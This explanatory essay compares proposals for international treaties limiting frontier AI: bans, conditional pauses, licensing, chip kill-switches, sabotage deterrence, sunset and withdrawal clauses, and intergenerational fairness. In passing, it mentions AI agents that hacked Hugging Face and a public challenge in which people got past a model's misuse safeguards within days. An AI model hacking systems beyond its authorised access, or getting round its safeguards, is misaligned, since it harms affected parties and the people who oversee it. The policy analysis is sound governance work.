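Kaplan is right that a ban needs a clearer boundary than the word "superintelligence". Scher and colleagues propose one. They would forbid large training runs whatever their purpose, and presume that anyone who breaks the limits is trying to build superintelligence. But these limits would also stop harmless models and a great deal of useful research, so Kaplan's objection is partly right. His point about data centres is weaker, because inspectors inside a building could learn much of what satellites cannot show.

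Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But that record shows restraint in using a weapon that nine countries have, whereas the ban would have to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence.

### Waiting for a bad test result

A less restrictive approach lets development continue until there is evidence of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, whose compute thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. It also proposes a "conditional" treaty under which auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

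Governments might accept this more readily than a ban because they would give up little unless the auditors found a problem. The network could build on the institutes that several countries already have. But each institute belongs to a government that may badly want its country's leading company to continue. An order to pause would be more believable if foreign institutes took part in the audit and no government could overrule them, but governments would find those conditions the hardest to accept.

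The main weakness is the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that changing a test's wording can alter the result, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. A model may also answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. When results are unclear, development continues if auditors must prove danger but stops if developers must prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil propose. Anthropic had unclear results of this kind in biology, so a treaty that did not specify who bears the burden of proof would probably fail in ordinary cases as well as extreme ones.

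Opponents of waiting also think the evidence may come too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". The best defence of the conditional treaty is political, because a limit that governments adopt now and tighten when tests turn out badly may do more good than a stricter one they never adopt.

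*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, applies a similar idea to companies. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and alert other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had understood the danger and put adequate precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett consider enforcing this through public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law.

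The scheme gives a company less reason to avoid looking for danger, since its rivals would have to pause too if it found any. If OpenAI and its rivals had signed such a contract before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, all of them would have had a duty to stop. The rivals would also have had a good reason to enforce the contract, because they would have lost money for as long as they waited. But competition authorities may object when rivals agree to halt work together. A company whose own model passed would also resent stopping because another company's model failed, and a company outside the contract could use the pause to catch up.

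### Licences and audits

In a licensing regime, a developer needs permission to train or release a frontier model and loses that permission if it breaks the conditions. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. Their companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

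In the earlier assurance game, that is true only of a state that fears catastrophe enough and trusts its rival to hold back. Audits can provide some of that trust, but they do little to change the mind of a government that thinks the danger is small.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes an emerging consensus among US legislators in favour of mandatory outside audits, but adds that international agreements "seem years away". President Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory federal licences.

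The larger difficulty is that a government has to punish its own companies, since an auditor can report a breach but cannot make a company stop. The government may willingly revoke a small developer's licence, but hesitate when its most advanced laboratory breaks the rules and a rival country is close behind.

### Trading access for compliance

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that certifies countries instead of individual companies. Members would put pressure on uncertified countries by refusing to import products that rely on those countries' AI and refusing to sell them specialised chips. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons gain help with civilian nuclear technology.

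The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes such a club. Only members could own large chip clusters, and they could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. This would give a country that buys all its advanced chips abroad a strong incentive to belong. The incentive would be weaker for the United States, which designs most of those chips, and for China, which is building its own chip industry.

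The countries that enforce the rules would also lose money. In April 2025 the United States blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, but in August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. The control was part of a rivalry, not a penalty under a treaty, but the government still gave up much of it when there was money to be made. A club would need enough suppliers and buyers as members that one government's reversal would not reopen the market.

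### Letting a rival switch off the chips

Scher and colleagues mention a stronger measure that they left out of the main draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently disable the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing permission to use them.

With a switch, the chips keep running until a rival decides to disable them, whereas with expiring permissions they stop by default, so nobody has to make a dangerous decision in a crisis. Either would be easier to carry out than a military strike, and therefore more believable.

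It would also be easier to abuse. A country could threaten to disable its rival's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute, or shut down its military AI at the start of a war. Requiring permission from, say, three of five countries would prevent a rival from acting alone, but a country that broke the agreement might then need only three allies to keep its chips running. The keys also would not affect chips that a country had hidden or built without them. The secure hardware is still years away, so supporters cannot yet show that it would withstand a determined government's attempts to remove it.

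### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage, rather than on promises, to restrain states. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain lasting dominance through AI, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state might begin by spying, then secretly disrupt training runs, and eventually attack data centres with cyberweapons or missiles.

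The state that fears losing the race enforces this scheme, so the enforcer has a strong motive to act. No government has to sign anything, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the current situation already resembles the scheme. They want governments to make the threat more stable by stating in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, however, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly happens out of sight. Rivals may disagree about when a project has become intolerable. A state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make its intentions harder to judge.

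History gives some reason to doubt that governments would carry out the threat against a major power. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964. President Johnson's government decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Attacking China now would be far more dangerous because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

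### Could enforcement cause a war or concentrate power?

Supporters of a ban accept that it might need force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban would need strict enforcement because some governments might proceed recklessly. The objection is that an attack meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a war, especially if the evidence was wrong, as it was in Iraq.

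Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack programmes they fear, and that clear rules would deter violations and make abuse less likely. Under their draft, a state that attacks must publicly explain its target and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. They also think leaders who understood the danger would consider limited force justified.

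Their precedents include the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the target had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the attacker, so these examples are weak evidence about a conflict between the United States and China. As a safeguard, the Executive Council would review each attack, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

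The other objection is that governments would gain new ways to control people by tracking chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence built by a private company. They suggest limiting the inspectors' authority and making inspections more transparent.

This reply is persuasive if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but not if a less intrusive agreement would work. It also leaves out other countries, whose companies would need American and Chinese permission even for medium-sized training runs. The two governments would hold most of the power over a technology that everyone uses. If both came to want superintelligence, they could amend the agreement and build it.

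### From a draft to a treaty

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' warnings demand urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. States could negotiate a treaty with detailed limits at once, or agree on general duties first and add the limits later, as they did when they followed a broad convention on the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol. They could also invoke the existing duty not to let their territory become a source of serious harm to other states. This would avoid years of negotiation, but the duty sets no compute limit and, like a treaty, would need someone to enforce it against a great power.

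Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three broad systems, which would deny countries the technology, verify restraint, or give one international body a monopoly, and concluded that it was too early to tell which was most feasible. Two years later, interest has grown, but countries are still not negotiating a binding limit for frontier models. After several leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed their words but said the situation required practical solutions.

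The table compares the proposals as of early December 2026. "Binding force" means the effect on a major power that wants to break the limit.

| Proposal | Binding force | Intrusiveness | Minimum membership | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft agreement | High on paper; depends on whether a rival would really attack | Very high: chips, training runs and researchers | United States and China, then nearly everyone | Full draft text, no negotiations |
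| Miotti's superintelligence ban | Uncertain; penalties aimed mainly at outsiders | Moderate to very high, depending on the definition | United States and China | Public campaign, no agreed boundary |
| Conditional treaty | Moderate if foreign auditors can order a pause | High for frontier developers | Countries with frontier developers | Some institutes exist, but tests are immature |
| Coordinated pausing | Low for states; moderate for companies under contract | Moderate: test results and pauses | All leading developers | Companies could start soon, subject to competition law |
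| Licences and audits | Low unless other states can penalise a lenient government | Moderate to high | United States and China | Some domestic audit laws, no international system |
| Access club | Low for the United States, moderate for China, high for chip importers | Moderate: chip sales and compliance checks | Main chip suppliers and large markets | Export controls exist, but without matching limits |
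| Jointly held keys | High for chips that contain them | Very high: a rival can stop the chips | United States and China | Secure hardware not ready |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Uncertain; depends on detection and willingness to escalate | High, through spying | None | Possible now, but without agreed limits |

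## Is it fair to bind future citizens, and how should a limit on AI end?

Scher and colleagues think their halt might last for decades. By its end, many of the people living under it would have had no part in adopting it, and if its makers had entrenched it well, those people could not easily lift it. People have long disputed whether that is fair. The most practical answer to the objection that it is unfair is for states to settle in the agreement itself how the limit can end.

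### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from the principle "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it yields but do not own it. Jefferson thought the dead have no such right and so cannot burden their successors, just as one independent country cannot burden another.

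He then calculated how long a law could last. French mortality tables implied that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years. Most of those who could have consented to a law would then be gone, and enforcing it after that, he wrote, would be "an act of force, and not of right". People live longer now. The same calculation would give 30 years if every adult lived to 81 and adults' ages were spread evenly.

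Jefferson anticipated the reply that later generations can repeal a law they dislike. He thought the power to repeal was not enough, because representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures, and bribery corrupts them, so a majority that wants repeal may not get it.

In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine attacked the English Parliament of 1689 for submitting its "posterities, for ever" to the new king and queen, and he mocked "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave". But unlike Jefferson, who thought laws should expire after 19 years, Paine accepted that an old law can bind people who are free to repeal it, because leaving it in place counts as consent. An ordinary statute limiting AI would therefore satisfy Paine, but it would satisfy Jefferson only for its first 19 years. A constitutional ban that needed a two-thirds majority to lift would trouble them both.

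In a reply to Jefferson summarized in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison argued that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who benefit from the improvements owe something in return. Avoiding an AI catastrophe would greatly benefit later citizens, but they would find it hard to tell how much they owed because they could not know whether the catastrophe would have happened otherwise.

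### One side's victory made permanent

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a constitution from two centuries ago should have such power over people today. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarizes Holmes's answer that people cannot decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding, and will make no progress if they reopen that procedure at every vote. On this view, founders who make the procedure hard to change give their successors the means to govern themselves. In *Passions and Constraint*, Holmes later developed the idea that restraints can strengthen democracy.

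This is a good defence of rules about elections and how parliaments pass laws. It is a weaker defence of a cap on training compute, which rules out a particular decision whatever procedure people use. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron draws this distinction in his criticism of Holmes, and reserves the word "precommitment" for rules that rule out particular choices. By his test, a rule that only the legislature may authorise training above a threshold is mostly a procedure, while a ban on such training is a precommitment. Holmes's argument could also justify the ban if superintelligence would end human self-government, but citizens disagree about whether it would.

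Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, bases his main objection on disagreement. Ulysses was one man who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. A community contains people who disagree in good faith the whole time, so when a later majority rejects what an earlier majority entrenched, the balance of opinion has shifted without anyone's judgement being impaired. Waldron therefore sees no reason to treat the earlier view as the community's real one, and on his account entrenchment just makes one side's victory permanent. If the worry is panic or sudden temptation, he thinks a delay before the vote would deal with it and leave the majority in charge.

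Waldron's other objection is that judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract principles, whereas Ulysses gave his sailors an exact order. The judges therefore end up deciding questions that citizens thought were theirs to decide. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is close to an exact order, but a ban on models that pose "unacceptable risk" would let whoever applied it decide the disputed question. Precise limits are thus easier to defend against this objection, although they also go out of date fastest.

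### Kis and Rothwell

Kis accepts both of Waldron's contrasts with Ulysses but thinks they also apply to parliaments. Members of an elected parliament are a tiny part of the people, may vote against what most citizens believe, and follow their own judgement instead of instructions. If disagreement and independent judgement made constitutional courts undemocratic, they would make parliaments undemocratic too, which Rousseau believed but Waldron does not.

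Kis compares procedures rather than a sober self and a bewitched one. One procedure may be more likely than another to allow correct decisions, even when everyone involved is calm and public-spirited. He calls this an epistemic asymmetry and argues that it gives a community reason to bind itself to the better procedure, provided citizens keep adequate control over the officials it empowers.

If lifting a limit on AI too early would be much worse than lifting it too late, requiring a supermajority to lift it would be the better procedure, because it makes early mistakes rarer even though it makes late ones more common. But someone who expects advanced AI to save millions of lives could think lifting the limit too late is worse, and use the same reasoning to reject the requirement. Kis gives a convincing account of how binding can be compatible with self-government, but people who disagree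 about AI will still disagree about which procedure is better.

In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) thinks that defenders and critics of constitutions share a mistaken assumption, that a commitment is real only if the people it binds imposed it on themselves. Defenders look for an indirect way in which citizens chose their constitution, and critics reply that they didn't choose it. Elster gave up the comparison with Ulysses partly for the critics' reason. Rothwell argues that whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. States already act as if this were true, since a new government inherits even treaties it would never have signed.

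If she is right, later citizens could have a genuine commitment to a limit on AI that they never chose. That would answer the complaint that an inherited limit is no commitment at all, but not Jefferson's complaint that such a limit is unfair to them.

### Two ways to leave successors no choice

Jefferson's principle can also support a limit. He objected to debt because a man might "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come". A generation that built a superintelligence it could not control would do its successors more harm, because they might have no decisions left to make. If a limit turns out to be mistaken, later citizens can lift it, though they will be poorer and some people will have died of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure.

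That comparison depends on future citizens being able to lift the limit, and AI could change this too. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years. The founders would store their aims digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. AI systems would replace officials, so the institution would not depend on people with their own wishes. For each new question, it could start a fresh copy of an original AI system and ask what the founders' aims required. Several copies could vote, to cancel out random changes in any one of them. If the institution also had military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from arming.

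Forethought says such an institution could preserve aims like a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is similar to a ban on superintelligence. It claims only that this would be feasible with AI that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend. Nobody yet knows how to build such AI. Forethought also points out that human extinction is a form of lock-in, and that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive.

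Governments have so far kept to their rules only while enough judges, soldiers and voters cooperated, and more than half of constitutions have lasted less than 20 years, roughly the term Jefferson proposed for them. AI enforcement could remove the need for that cooperation, and with it the way later generations have escaped their ancestors' mistakes. A limit on AI is less reliable if people enforce it than if AI does, but much less dangerous to the people who inherit it.

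### Sunsets and reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. This was Jefferson's remedy, and it shifts the advantage of deadlock from the rule's supporters to its opponents. In the US Senate, 41 members can normally block the repeal of a limit, but if the limit had a sunset, 41 members could end it by blocking its renewal. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

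An end date also weakens the threat that deters rivals from cheating. In the repeated game described earlier, a state holds back because it would lose the benefits of later restraint if it cheated, but in a treaty's last year there may be no later restraint to lose. Suppose that a rival needs a year to discover cheating and that a renewed treaty would last indefinitely. A state that races in the final year gains 2 (5 instead of 3), but loses 2 in every later year if the treaty would otherwise have continued. It will hold back only if it puts the chance of renewal at (1 − d)/d or higher, which is 11% for a patient state with a d of 0.9 and 67% for a less patient one with a d of 0.6. The problem is smaller if both states fear catastrophe so much that neither wants to race alone, because restraint is then worthwhile even in the final year.

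End dates are nevertheless common. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos (2016) found that most treaties in a random sample have a fixed duration, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Her earlier *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) explains end dates as insurance for states, which are more willing to sign a deal that ends when they cannot predict whether it will keep benefiting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially had a 25-year term, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. A short first term can therefore lead to a permanent commitment if the treaty works well enough for its members to want one.

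A review body offers a less abrupt way to end a limit. It examines the limit periodically and recommends or decides whether to change it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but a limit that is easy to revise encourages companies to wait and lobby. The limit's credibility then depends on who appoints the reviewers. Reviewers with ties to AI companies may loosen the limit too soon, while those whose jobs depend on it may keep it too long.

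### Escape and withdrawal

An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving the treaty. According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, governments used the main escape clause in world trade 150 times from 1950 to 1994 to protect industries from import surges. They were supposed to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation, which would have discouraged abuse, but both almost disappeared over time. Governments came to rely instead on conditions that a state had to prove it met, and other states could challenge its claim before a tribunal.

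Human rights treaties contain clauses that let states suspend some rights in an emergency. One study that Helfer reviews, covering 1976 to 2007, found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses openly. They usually stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that faced little check at home, where people most needed protection, gave less information and kept suspensions going for years.

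Escape clauses also fit AI badly because a state that suspended a compute cap for six months would still have any model it trained in that time. A tariff, by contrast, ends when the government removes it. The treaty could require the state to delete the model, but inspectors could never be sure that no copy remained.

A withdrawal clause lets a state leave a treaty permanently. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found such clauses in 60%, though in fewer than half of the security agreements. The usual notice period is six or twelve months. States leave treaties more often than lawyers once assumed. Helfer counted 1,546 departures between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties.

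Koremenos and Nau also found a pattern that matches the distinction between rivalry and temptation. In cases of rivalry, where members have an incentive to cheat one another, treaties tend to have longer notice periods, which give the others time to respond. In cases of temptation, where a treaty is meant to hold governments to their own plans, treaties tend to have longer waiting periods, during which nobody may leave. Under the Paris Agreement, no member could give notice for the first three years, and notice took another year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on the day after the 2020 election. Because the next president rejoined, the country was outside for only 107 days, as Huikuri (2023) recounts. The delay protected American membership more than American climate policy, which the administration was free to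 weaken in the meantime.

### Conditions for relaxing a limit

Withdrawal clauses cover a member that wants to leave, but not how to judge when the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance on this in eight precedents, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None of them states criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

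| Treaty | Fixed term or waiting period | Notice to leave | Must a state give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | 15-year term | 6 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years | 2 years, ending the treaty for everyone | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | None | 12 months, longer during a war | Yes, extraordinary events |
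| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | None | 6 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | 3 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement | 3-year wait | 12 months | No |
| Vienna Convention on ozone and Montreal Protocol | 4-year wait | 12 months | No |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

Finke imagines a cap on training compute that the NATO countries and China have signed. A few weaker states remain outside, and no signatory can switch off another's chips, so a violator mainly risks its reputation. Meeting a "relaxation condition" would raise the cap, probably in several steps. Finke grades seven possible conditions on four tests, ranked in order of priority. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition tracks whether AI has really become safe to develop, even when companies try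 to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. The second is how much sovereignty the condition leaves to states, the third is whether everyone can tell if it has been met, and the fourth is whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
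| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition to be specified later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and a few look generous. An absence of incidents gets a high grade for verifiability, yet Finke notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A period without incidents under the cap would also reveal little about the stronger models allowed after it ended.

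Countries that develop frontier AI together in a global project could balance progress against safety without racing each other. But if the cap could not rise until a particular country joined, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option graded high for accuracy, but it is hard to specify. An expert council could judge whether the danger had fallen, but governments might weigh unemployment or rogue AI differently from the council and resent its power. A technical test would be clearer but could easily mislead. Finke describes a trial of safeguards against misuse in which testers spent 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. States that had raised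 the cap after the first result would have acted too early.

Finke therefore recommends that the treaty run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing its limits. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The members would then have to agree on the conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention, under which governments studied the ozone layer before agreeing on limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster, Finke would set the limits first and the terms for loosening them later.

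Postponing the hardest question is sensible when nobody can answer it yet, but it leaves the recommended option without a grade for accuracy, the test Finke considers most important. The default also favours whichever member most wants to race, since that member can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire. If the cap instead stayed in force until members agreed to raise it, the most cautious member could block any increase, which would be safer but closer to what Jefferson feared.

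A cap on compute alone would also loosen as algorithms improved, without anyone agreeing to it, so much of the relaxation might happen before the organisation finished setting its conditions.

### Why four months' notice?

Finke's treaty would also let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, and Finke recommends four months' notice. The period is based on how quickly a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, could build a data centre after obtaining enough chips for a training run at the cap. Members should be free to respond by the time the centre is ready. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but a developer has completed a frontier data centre in about four.

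The notice period ends just as the centre opens only if members discover the construction on the day it begins. If they discover it two months later, the period ends two months after the centre opens. By then, an outsider with the 20,000 chips of the earlier example could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations. This need not be a disaster, because the members would still have their existing lead. Faster construction would make a four-month period too long, while reliable tracking of chips would give more warning and make a longer period acceptable.

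The four-month notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements Finke compares it with using Koremenos and Nau's data. Koremenos and Nau's finding about cheating also supports a longer period, because the danger may come from a member as well as an outsider. A government that had secretly prepared to race could give notice and lawfully exceed the cap four months later. But several of the arms treaties in the table allow exit within three to six months, perhaps because states will not accept being exposed for long when they believe their survival is at stake. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

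States could also write separate terms for the two dangers. A member could leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building the capacity to exceed the cap, and after a year or more in any other case. Members would have to trust the inspectors to confirm such a buildup quickly, and a government that thought the inspectors were stalling might leave anyway.
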